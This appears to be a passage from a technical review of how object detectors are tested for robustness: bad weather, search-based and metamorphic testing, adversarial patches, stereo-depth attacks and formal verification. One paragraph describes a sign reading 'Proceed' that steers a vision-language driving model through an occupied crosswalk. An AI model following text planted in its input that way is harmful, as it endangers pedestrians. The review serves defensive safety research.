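In a second experiment, the researchers tested detectors that a student racing team uses to find cones beside a track. Additional training on synthetic images of the same seven conditions raised the average from 83.9% to 89.6%, but further training did not raise it more. In snow, all the retrained versions did worse than the original. The overall gain may be partly due to training on the same kind of synthetic image used in the test, which is why the 2019 benchmark kept its corruptions out of training.

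### Clear-weather detectors in real bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used real images instead. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. They then tested them on 3,563 other clear images from BDD100K and on 3,134 images from ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The score is mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for cars, buses, trucks and people:

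| Detector | Clear score | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night | Average ACDC score | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.00% | 29.38% | 23.53% | 57.51% | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.15% | 24.57% | 23.32% | 52.76% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.00% | 24.11% | 24.36% | 53.58% | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.00% | 19.15% | 16.05% | 50.39% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
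| DETR | 0.28 | 2.97% | 35.39% | 24.40% | 62.90% | 0.19 | 0.69 |

DETR, a transformer-based detector, had the largest drop, 62.90% at night, and retained the smallest share of its score (0.6859). Faster R-CNN retained the largest share, but YOLO11m had a higher average score in bad conditions, so a developer who selected by the share retained would choose a detector that performs worse in those conditions.

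The classes differ widely, as the results for YOLO11m show:

| Class | Objects at night | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 | 0.64% | 5.76% | 0.00% | 21.61% |
| Bus | 57 | 0.00% | 51.99% | 58.24% | 77.65% |
| Truck | 22 | 0.00% | 21.33% | 38.13% | 90.96% |
| Person | 829 | 10.22% | 23.58% | 9.95% | 34.58% |

The 22 trucks count as much in the night score as the 2,000 cars. Each of the three YOLO models found five of these trucks, and with so few examples, the 95% interval for the share found is about 8% to 45%. When only cars and people are counted, the night drop is 27% instead of 54% for YOLO11m and 39% instead of 63% for DETR, though night is still the hardest condition.

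The fog result has the opposite problem. The foggy images contain only 23 buses, and YOLO11m scored higher on them than on buses in clear weather. This raised its overall fog score slightly above its clear score, and the researchers' formula counts every such gain as a drop of zero. With buses excluded, YOLO11m's score falls by 2% in fog. All five detectors scored 9% to 13% lower on people, the most vulnerable road users, but the near-zero averages hide this loss.

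Mahin and colleagues attribute the drops to weather and light, but BDD100K and ACDC were also recorded in different places with different cameras. The bus results suggest that these differences matter. In rain, YOLO11m's score fell 52% for buses and 24% for people, although a bus is much larger and should be easier to see. The detector may have failed to recognize unfamiliar bus designs because it was trained on only 2,732 buses, compared with 139,549 cars. Isolating the effect of weather would require clear daytime images taken in the same places and with the same camera as the bad-weather images. Michaelis and colleagues came closer to this in 2019 by training on clear BDD100K images and testing on clear, rainy and snowy images from the same dataset, although the rainy drives may still show different streets.

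The comparison between detectors is also uncertain because the researchers trained each one with a single random seed and report no confidence intervals. DETR scored only 0.28 even in clear weather. The shared training settings may not have suited it, so its result is weak evidence about transformer-based detectors in general.

In the same study, expected calibration error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night for DETR, and from 0.20 to 0.26 for Faster R-CNN. For the YOLO models, it stayed below 0.03 in all conditions and was slightly lower in bad conditions than in clear weather. Expected calibration error ignores missed objects, so it could stay flat or fall even when the YOLO models lost more than half their score at night.

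### Whether synthetic tests predict real performance

Synthetically corrupted images are easy to produce and let engineers change one factor at a time. Real bad-weather images contain effects that the software leaves out, but they are scarce and usually differ from clear images in several ways at once. Testing on synthetic images would be enough if the results predicted how the model performs on real ones.

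Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, examined this for segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They trained the models on clear street scenes from Cityscapes and compared their scores on 15 synthetic corruptions of medium strength with their scores on ACDC:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
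|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The researchers conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute when comparing models, and that there is no need to collect such images outdoors. The data support a narrower claim, because a correlation shows whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the other, but not how much performance they lose. If every model lost 10% in synthetic snow and 50% in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but an engineer who relied on the synthetic test would greatly underestimate the danger.

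It is also odd that synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. One explanation is that stronger models do better on almost any test, so part of the correlation has little to do with weather. The poor match between the brightness corruption and night is less surprising, since the corruption makes images lighter.

Tests on artificially darkened images can give very different results from tests on real night images. In the Oxford Brookes experiment, artificial darkness was one of the easiest conditions, and the detectors' confidence held until the images were at least 90% dark. On real night images, the five detectors tested by Mahin and colleagues lost more than half their score. The two studies used different models and images, so their results aren't directly comparable, but software that only darkens a daytime photograph leaves out headlights, reflections,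 sensor noise and the blur of a longer exposure.

The best way to compare miss rates on real and synthetic fog images is to use matched recordings. Engineers record the same street with the same camera on a clear day and a foggy day, and measure the visibility in the fog. Then they add synthetic fog with the same visibility to the clear images and compare the miss rates at each distance. Even if the rates differ, the synthetic images are still useful for finding the model's weaknesses.

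### Dirt, glare and combined conditions

Dirt on the lens stays in the same part of the image from frame to frame. A spot 60 pixels across can hide a child 40 metres away, who appears about 55 pixels tall. If the car and the child both move at constant speed on a collision course, the child's direction from the car doesn't change, so the child stays behind the spot until their image outgrows it. A tracker can't fill in that many missed frames. Test software should therefore keep the dirt in one place throughout a video, because placing it randomly in each frame would spread out the missed detections and make the system look safer than it is.

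Combined conditions can cause failures that separate tests don't reveal. Suppose a detector needs 30% of an object's normal contrast, and fog and weak light each leave 50%. The detector passes both tests, but together the two conditions leave only 25%.

Vassilev and colleagues tested many such combinations in their stop-sign study. In the CARLA simulator, they used three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and four levels of obstruction, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second series added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more obstacles. The five detectors, two YOLO models and three transformer-based models, again had to reach a mean confidence of 0.75 before the stopping distance, here 25.55 metres. Dense fog and a low sun reduced performance the most.

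The published examples are less clear about combinations. In four of them, a parked ambulance partly hides the sign:

| Weather and light | Distance at which mean confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day | About 13.5 metres |
| Heavy rain at night | About 12.5 metres |
| Heavy rain by day | 11 to 12 metres |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night | 11 to 12 metres |

The ambulance alone delayed detection far beyond the limit, and bad weather added only another metre or two. Heavy rain at night also made the confidence unstable, and it fell from 0.68 to 0.55 as the car came closer. To measure how weather and obstruction interact, engineers need to compare four cases: neither, weather alone, obstruction alone, and both together.

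The study's glare example, which also uses an altered stop sign, is weak evidence. The researchers describe the sun as directly ahead of the car, but they list its height as −10 degrees, which is below the horizon. The mean confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40, the same as for the altered sign under a high sun.

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real test car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 10 mph, mean confidence rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, confidence stayed near zero until the car was closer than the stopping distance of 19 metres. All five models agreed at that point, so comparing their outputs would have given no warning. The drives confirm that obstruction can delay or interrupt detection, but they did not test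 fog, rain or darkness. The researchers note that CARLA simplifies weather and that its cameras produce sharp images even at high speed, so the simulated results leave out motion blur.

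## Searching for failures and testing against deceptive objects

Tests with fixed conditions can miss a failure that occurs only under conditions between the ones tested. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian only when the sun's height, the sun's direction and the brightness of the pedestrian's coat each fall within a particular tenth of their range. That is one combination of conditions in 1,000, so a fixed set of 500 randomly chosen encounters has only a 39% chance of including it. A search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. If the detector's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as the sun gets lower, the next test uses an even lower sun position.

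### The search loop

Most searches follow the same steps:

1. Describe the scene or the image change with a few numbers, and give each a permitted range.
2. Run the model on a first batch of random settings.
3. Score how close each result came to a failure, for example by the confidence of the correct box.
4. Combine and slightly alter the settings that came closest, run the model on the new ones, and repeat until the test budget runs out.
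5. Group the failures by type and likely cause, since hundreds of them may come from one weakness.

The score in step 3 has to start changing before the detector fails. If confidence stays at 0.9 until the detector misses the pedestrian, the score can't guide the search, which then does no better than random testing. The ranges in step 1 matter as much, because a search with overly wide ranges will soon find failures in images that no camera would record.

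*Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) applied such a loop to a robot at the Danish Technological Institute that takes used laptops apart to replace their screens. The robot relies on a detector to find screws, and a wrong detection can lead it to damage the laptop. The paper's tool, PROBE, adds one soft-edged spot of colour to a photograph, a little like a reflection or a stain. The spot has seven parameters: two for its position, one for its radius (8 to 80 pixels), one for how quickly it fades towards the edge, and three for how much it changes red, green and blue (by at most 48 on a scale of 0 to 255).

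PROBE tries to minimise three quantities at once:

- the average confidence of the best box with the right class for each object
- the average IoU of these boxes with the labelled ones
- the size of the change, which is the share of the image affected multiplied by the relative strength of the colour shift

These goals conflict because a stronger spot usually has a greater effect. PROBE therefore uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a range of compromises, from faint spots with little effect to strong ones that hide a screw. Each run evaluated 40 spots in each of 500 generations, for a total of 20,000 evaluations, and the researchers did ten runs per photograph. As a baseline, they ran random search with the same number of evaluations and the same ranges.

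They tested three YOLOv11 detectors on photographs from the detectors' own training data:

| Detector's training data | Photographs tested | Changes causing failure, PROBE | Changes causing failure, random search | Average size of failing changes, PROBE / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 331 | 26.3% | 9.9% | 0.0112 / 0.0152 |
| Screws and other objects | 400 | 23.3% | 6.4% | 0.0135 / 0.0218 |
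| Extended with screw fixtures | 71 | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0039 / 0.0152 |

PROBE's final spots caused failures 2.7 to 6.9 times as often as random ones, and the failing spots were smaller or fainter. These figures may be too favourable to the detectors, which had trained on the same photographs. On 25 photographs that none of them had trained on, the shares of PROBE's spots that caused failures were 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2%.

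When the researchers grouped the failures, they found that the first two detectors mostly assigned the wrong class, while the third mostly misplaced the bounding box, which could send the screwdriver to the wrong spot. They ran the detectors on photographs rather than on the working robot, so the study doesn't show how often a laptop would be damaged.

### Metamorphic testing

A search can produce far more images than people can label. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for labels by checking whether a model's outputs for two related images differ only as expected. If an engineer makes an image slightly brighter, the detector should still find the same objects. If the image is mirrored, the boxes should move to the mirrored positions. Any other result is a violation to investigate.

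Like Pettersen and Zhu's comparison of original and degraded images, the method doesn't count a pedestrian that the detector misses both before and after the image is changed. The change must also leave every object recognisable.

Suh, Lee and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Test-Based Robustness Evaluation of Object Detection Models in Safety Critical Systems*, trained three detectors based on YOLOv5. They applied 11 changes: rotation to the left and right, tilt in four directions, blur, darkness with noise, rain, snow and lens flare. In each of 100 rounds, they drew 50 test images at random and calculated how often the result after a change matched the result for the original image:

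| Detector | mAP | Results that stayed the same | Most harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93.2% | 35.8% | Left rotation |
| Traffic lights | 98.2% | 86.1% | Snow |
| Traffic signs | 67.8% | 36.9% | Darkness with noise |

The pedestrian detector had a high mAP but was no more consistent than the much weaker traffic-sign detector, so accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to robustness here.

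However, the 35.8% score is weak evidence about pedestrian detection on the road. Six of the 11 changes are rotations or tilts, and the rotations go up to 175 degrees, which turns a pedestrian almost upside down. A car's camera rarely captures pedestrians at such angles, yet left rotation hurt this detector most. The 95% confidence interval, 35.2% to 36.4%, accounts only for the random choice of images, and another list of changes could give a very different result. The score also doesn't show how strong a change the detector can withstand, because the formula has just one yes-or-no entry per change and image, although the researchers applied each change at 5 to 35 strengths.

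Metamorphic checks can also reveal a detector that is close to failing. Isaku and colleagues looked at the spots that had caused no failure and counted a violation if confidence or IoU changed by more than 0.05. The black-screw detector's confidence changed by more than this in 17.8% of these cases, compared with about 1% for the detector trained with fixtures. In the researchers' example, a screw whose IoU drops from 0.92 to 0.78 still counts as detected, but the robot might no longer remove it cleanly.

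### Mapping combined changes with TestifAI

PROBE finds individual failures but needs 200,000 evaluations per photograph. Engineers may also want an overview of how performance falls when several conditions combine, obtained with less computation. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) arranges tests of these combinations in a grid. With three kinds of change, each at a severity from 0 to 5, the grid has 6³ = 216 cells. Each cell's score is the share of images that the model still gets right.

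One cell contains no change, 15 contain one, 75 contain two and 125 contain all three. TestifAI tests the 91 cells with at most two changes, then trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on those results to predict the other 125. It doesn't simply multiply the scores for separate changes, because changes often interact. If they acted independently, scores of 90%, 80% and 70% for three separate changes would give 50.4% for all three together. Engineers can then query the grid, for example for the average score at high blur and low contrast.

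One of the five benchmarks used a YOLOv11 detector on 1,000 street images with changes in position, scale and contrast. The full grid required 216,000 model runs. Predicting the scores for cells with all three changes cut this to about 90,000, and ending each test once its score had settled cut it to 58,000, a 73% reduction. The reduction grows with the number of types of change. With four types, only 171 of the 1,296 cells contain two changes or fewer.

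Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7% for scores averaged over parts of the grid. Over 90% of the predictions for single cells were within 10 percentage points of the true score, but this count includes the cells used for training. In the most severe part of the grid, where all three changes have a severity of at least 3, every cell is predicted, and the error of the average reached 10.9 points. These predictions are far too imprecise to verify a requirement of 99%, so the grid is more useful for deciding where to run real tests.

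TestifAI may also miss a failure that occurs only when all three changes are present, because tests with two changes don't reveal it. Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of three-change tests improved the predictions. Some combinations also make an image unrecognisable. The researchers' automatic realism score did not reliably detect these images, because images with the same score could be easy or impossible to identify.

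### Adversarial objects in digital and physical tests

An adversarial object is designed to make a model fail on a scene that a person would still understand. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys many examples. A printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from a detector, and sunlight reflected by a mirror onto a 30 km/h sign led a classifier to read it as 80. Other attacks create phantoms, such as an image of a pedestrian on an electronic display.

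In a digital test, software inserts the pattern into stored images. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it leaves out many of the effects that change how a printed pattern appears to a camera. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a patch 50 cm wide is 33 pixels wide at 30 metres, and a 1 cm detail is smaller than a pixel. Printing also alters colours, and a patch looks narrower from the side. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) describes flat patches as inevitably limited when angles and distances vary. In *Cheating Stereo Matching*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) instead cover the whole object with a pattern so that the attack works from different viewpoints.

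Digital and physical test results can differ greatly. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures that misled distance estimates in digital tests worked poorly as physical patches. In one example, a model estimated the distance to a simple repeated patch as 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7 metres.

A physical test should therefore cover the distances, angles and light levels in the ODD. It also needs a plain board of the same size as a control, because any board fixed to a car might disturb the detector. An independent instrument should measure the true distance. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a ground vehicle drove towards each patch, stopped 2 metres away and collected about 144 image pairs per test. The researchers had no lidar, so they calculated the reference distances from camera images. Errors in those images could therefore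 affect the reference too.

### Striped patterns and stereo cameras

Many robots and some vehicles measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software matches a point in one image to the same point in the other and measures the disparity, the shift between its two positions. The distance is the focal length in pixels times the spacing of the lenses, divided by the disparity. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that repetitive patterns make the matching ambiguous because several places look identical.

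For example, a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart should measure a disparity of 700 × 0.12 / 10 = 8.4 pixels for a striped fence 10 metres away. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels and the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, the disparity becomes 12.4 or 4.4 pixels, and the fence appears to be 6.8 or 19.1 metres away. Even if a detector drew a perfect box around an object with such a pattern, the car would brake at the wrong time.

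Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control the estimated distance of a real obstacle. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. In a simulator, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h.

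The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, causing the perception system to underestimate the distance to part of it. Existing defences did not work, so the team developed a method that recognises ambiguous matches and suppresses the wrong distance estimates.

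The 20 and 12 metre errors are the largest that a deliberate attack produced, so they don't show how large the error would be for an ordinary fence. The nearly correct estimate in *DepthVanish* suggests that repetition alone doesn't always cause an error. The studies used different patterns and equipment, so developers need to test their own camera and matching software.

### Whether attacks matter for accidental safety

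Critics of adversarial testing can point out that an optimised patch will almost never appear on a road by chance. Vehicles can also rely on other information. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, argues that obscuring a stop sign has limited effect in practice because a self-driving car will still sense cross traffic and brake.

This argument works better for missed objects than for phantom objects. If a car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can cause a dangerous stop by deceiving just one sensor. Ismail's article also describes an attack that gets around such safeguards. In a study of models that interpret both images and text, a sign with the word "Proceed" could direct a driving model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it.

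Some of the errors that attackers cause can also occur without an attack. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida study, calls the stereo errors a safety problem because striped fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause them. Lenses also get scratched in normal use. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera disturbed the distance estimate even though the other lens was clean. The researchers chose their scratches to cause errors, so accidental ones may do less harm.

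Adversarial tests are therefore relevant to accidental safety when the cause of the failure also exists in the ODD. For stereo cameras, engineers can check this by recording fences, grilles and blinds along the vehicle's routes and comparing the stereo distances with lidar. This would show how often an error is large enough to change the braking decision. Deliberate attacks need a separate security assessment because attackers can choose the place and time, and can use a pattern more often than it appears in normal traffic.

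### Failures found and failure rates

In the PROBE results, the share of failing tests depended on the search method and the photographs. The same black-screw detector failed 9.9% of tests with random search and 26.3% with PROBE on the training photographs, and 24.3% and 42.9% on the new ones. These figures can't be read as the share of laptops on which the robot would fail, because nobody measured how often such spots occur in the workshop.

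The number of failures is just as hard to interpret. PROBE found 34,880 failing changes for this detector, but they came from only 331 photographs, an average of 105 each. Suppose a search for failures in a car's vision model finds 500 with a low sun behind a white truck, which the car meets once in 10,000 hours, and one at a wet crossing, which it meets every hour. The failure at the crossing is far more urgent. To estimate a failure rate, engineers have to weight each situation by how often it occurs in service, as they do in importance sampling.

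A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either. The rule of three requires independent trials drawn from the conditions in service, and a search deliberately samples different conditions. It also doesn't rule out failures within the permitted ranges, which would take a mathematical proof.

### Retesting after a fix

Developers often add the failures they find to the training data. Isaku and colleagues recommend this and also suggest reusing old failures to test new versions of a model. But a detector can learn the known cases and keep the underlying weakness. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* trained a model to withstand its attack, then ran the search again on the improved model and found scratches that still worked.

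The PROBE data show that replaying old cases can be misleading. When the researchers applied the spots found for the black-screw detector to the detector trained with fixtures, only 0.8% caused a failure, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the detector was almost immune. A new search aimed at that detector reached 15.2% on the same 25 photographs.

After a fix, engineers should therefore run a new search from different starting points and test the model on groups of failures they kept out of training. They also need to repeat the ordinary tests, as after any retraining. If they understand the cause of a failure, they may be able to correct it directly. The Florida team did this by changing how the software handles repeated patterns instead of training it on more examples of them.

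## Mathematical proofs of robustness

Even if a search finds no failures, there may be some among the images it didn't try. A mathematical proof can rule out failures for a limited set of images. Engineers define the set, for example every image whose pixel values differ from those of a given photograph by at most one brightness step. They also set a requirement for the output, such as a confidence above 0.3. Verification software then proves that the output meets the requirement for the whole set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time without reaching a decision.

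Even a small colour image of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3⁸¹¹² possible images, far too many to test one by one.

### Interval bounds

The simplest proof method replaces every number in the network with a range. Suppose a neuron computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, where *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Its lowest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. If the detector reports an object whenever this output is above 0.3, it will report the object for every input in the set.

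The ranges tend to become too wide over several layers. Suppose a second neuron computes 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, which lies between 1.0 and 1.6, and the next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. The *x*₁ terms cancel, so the true result is 2*x*₂, between 0.4 and 0.8. Interval propagation uses only the two neurons' ranges, so it gives 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 as the lowest result and 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 as the highest. The true score always passes the threshold of 0.3, but the bounds no longer prove it because the lower one is 0.

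Methods such as CROWN carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, so they would find the exact answer here. They lose precision at ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. If a neuron's input can be negative or positive, no single straight line describes its output, so the method must enclose it between two lines.

### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound divides the set into parts and computes bounds for each part. In the example, cutting the range of *x*₁ in half raises the interval method's lower bound from 0 to 0.2. Cutting it into eight equal parts raises the bound to 0.35, which is enough for the proof.

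An image has too many pixels to split all their ranges, so many tools split at ReLU neurons instead. One part covers a neuron's negative inputs and the other its positive inputs, and the neuron's output is linear within each part. Each split can double the number of parts, so splitting at 30 neurons can produce about a billion parts. The software drops each part once it is proved, which usually keeps the number much lower, but it still runs out of time on difficult cases.

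### Why detectors are harder to verify

Proving a classifier robust only requires showing that the correct class keeps the highest score. A detector has many more outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a heavily reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector that still produces 845 candidate boxes, or 21,125 numbers, for one 52-by-52 image.

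The proof also has to bound how far a box can move. IoU is a nonlinear ratio of areas, but most verification tools handle only linear bounds. Removing duplicate boxes can also make the output change abruptly. If two overlapping boxes have confidences of 0.80 and 0.79, a tiny change in the image can reverse their order and change which box the software keeps. A proof for the complete detector has to cover both outcomes.

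### Proving the position of a runway box

In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues proved minimum IoU values for a detector that finds a runway during landing. The researchers, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, first used existing software to find a range for each of the four box coordinates, then calculated the lowest IoU of any box within those ranges.

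For example, suppose the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels and each side of the predicted box can be off by up to 10 pixels. The smallest possible overlap is 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels, and the largest possible predicted box is 120 × 120 = 14,400 pixels. Bounding each step of the IoU formula separately combines these two values and gives 6,400 / (10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400) = 0.36, which is too low because no single box has both. Cohen and colleagues showed that IoU rises as any side moves closer to its true position, so the worst box must have every side at one end of its range. Checking the 16 boxes that fit this description gives an exact minimum of 0.64, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5.

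They tested the method on 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather, scaled to 256 by 256 pixels. The network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 17 million weights going by the layer sizes, and outputs a single box. The table shows the share of boxes with a proved IoU of at least 0.5, using CROWN for the coordinate ranges:

| Change to the image | Largest change | Exact IoU bounds | Separate bounds for each step |
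|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, different for each pixel | 0.0004 | 97.2% | 25.0% |
| Noise, different for each pixel | 0.0006 | 75.0% | 2.8% |
| Noise, different for each pixel | 0.0008 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Brightness, same for all pixels | 0.004 | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| Brightness, same for all pixels | 0.006 | 86.1% | 38.9% |
| Brightness, same for all pixels | 0.008 | 66.7% | 11.1% |

Plain interval propagation, used instead of CROWN, could not prove robustness for any box. Calculating the IoU bounds took negligible time compared with finding the coordinate ranges.

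The permitted changes are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image corresponds to about 0.004. Noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of a level, while rounding brightness to the nearest level can cause an error of up to half a level. An unproved box may still be correct, because the coordinate ranges may be wider than the range of the detector's real outputs.

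The proofs also cover only the first part of a landing system. In a design by the company Daedalean, a second network finds the runway's corners in the part of the image the detector selected. An earlier study could prove such a network correct on all its images only when the noise was no more than 0.00000001. Cohen and colleagues combined the results for the two networks by taking the smaller limit for each kind of change, a method they called naive. This doesn't prove the whole system robust, because a shifted box gives the second network a different part of the image. Cohen and colleagues left standard YOLO detectors and the removal of duplicate boxes to future work.

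### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP runs verification tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The table shows four image benchmarks from July 2026, with the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound:

| Benchmark | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
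| CCTSDB-YOLO, with two varying inputs | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| MetaRoom, a classifier of indoor objects under camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The time limit for the reduced YOLOv2 averaged five minutes per property. SuperSimple, a tool that computes linear bounds without branching, proved eight of the 72 properties. This suggests that branching helps a great deal, although the winner also used a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not.

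The YOLOv2 result, 66 out of 72, is weaker evidence of road safety than it appears. Each property requires only that at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence, so a phantom object elsewhere in the image wouldn't violate it. The proofs also apply to the network's raw output, before duplicate removal. In addition, the developers had trained the network to resist small image changes.

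The traffic-sign classifiers reached accuracies of up to 96% on German signs, yet no tool proved any of their 45 properties. A network can be hard to verify for reasons other than its size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, 15 of them in under 30 seconds and the other three in about 18 minutes each. These properties covered changes to as little as one pixel and as many as all 150,528 input values.

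A reported proof can also be wrong. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of two small image classifiers, taking about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The competition's rules count a reported proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed most images with easily found counterexamples. The full score therefore doesn't show that ACT's extra proofs are correct, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

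*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports faults in both the design and the code of earlier tools, and presents a tool that its developers proved correct. Engineers who rely on a proof should at least check it with a second, independently written tool. They also need a new proof after compressing the model, because compression changes its calculations.

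### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee without analysing the network's layers, so it also works for large detectors. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, adapted it to detectors by treating box coordinates as numbers to predict and taking their median:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Run the detector on every copy and match the boxes that belong to the same object.
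3. Use the median of each coordinate as the final result.
4. Calculate from the spread of the results how far this median could move if the original image changed by a limited amount.

The median is safer than the mean because a few extreme results barely affect it. If five copies put a box's left side at 100, 101, 102, 103 and 900 pixels, the median is 102 but the mean is 261.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. It covers changes up to a set total size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the total change is at most 0.125, the median result for the changed image must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original results. With 2,000 copies, these percentiles are at about positions 617 and 1,383 in the sorted list. Because the copies are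 only a sample, engineers use positions farther apart, about 564 and 1,436, so that the guarantee for one coordinate holds with 99% confidence.

Raising the confidence to 99.9999% only moves the positions to about 516 and 1,484. This takes much less work than showing by road tests that failures are equally rare, but the confidence applies to the calculation for one image, not to the detector's failure rate in traffic.

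The running time is a bigger problem. If one detector run takes 10 milliseconds, 2,000 runs take 20 seconds, and a car at 14 m/s travels 280 metres in that time. Parallel hardware can shorten the delay, but *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, describes such methods as difficult to deploy where detection delay is critical. They are easier to use on recorded images, but the guarantee then applies only to the smoothed detector, not the faster one in the car.

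Smoothing can also reduce accuracy, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 (about 64 brightness levels) can hide a distant pedestrian 10 pixels tall. According to *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), which applies median smoothing to image-quality scores, removing noise from the copies before detection improves accuracy. The permitted change remains small. A total change of 0.125, spread evenly over a 256-by-256 colour image, alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

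### Camera movement and other physical changes

EASA's MLEAP project distinguishes image changes at the level of pixels, domains, objects, scenes and scenarios. A set of small pixel changes covers only the first level, so it doesn't include raindrops on the lens that bend light, or a type of vehicle the detector has never seen.

Making the pixel ranges wider doesn't solve this. If the camera turns slightly, a pixel at the edge of a white road marking can change from black to white. If every pixel could change that much, the ranges would include every possible image, and no detector could pass.

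A more useful set contains the images the camera would produce as its position or angle varies. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, calculate bounds on such sets for flat scenes such as road signs and runways. For each pixel, they calculate how its value changes as the camera moves and draw straight lines above and below the resulting curve. They then use the curve's steepest possible slope to find how far it could cross these lines between the calculated points, and move the lines outwards by that amount. A verification tool checks the network against these bounds.

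The researchers, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, tried the method on a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify its answer for only 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 cm, and for 1% when it rotated by up to 1 degree. An aircraft flying at 60 m/s covers 10 cm in less than two thousandths of a second. The network's developers had not trained it for robustness, so these figures don't show what a network trained for robustness could achieve.

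The tool proved 0% of the traffic-sign classifiers' answers stable for rotations of up to 5 degrees and movements of up to 1 metre. Verification took an average of 89 minutes, and 178 attempts timed out, so some of these answers may be stable even though the tool couldn't prove it. The method assumes that nothing hides part of the sign or runway as the camera moves.

By comparison, the 93 proofs for MetaRoom cover much smaller movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The share proved therefore means little unless the size of the movement is reported with it.

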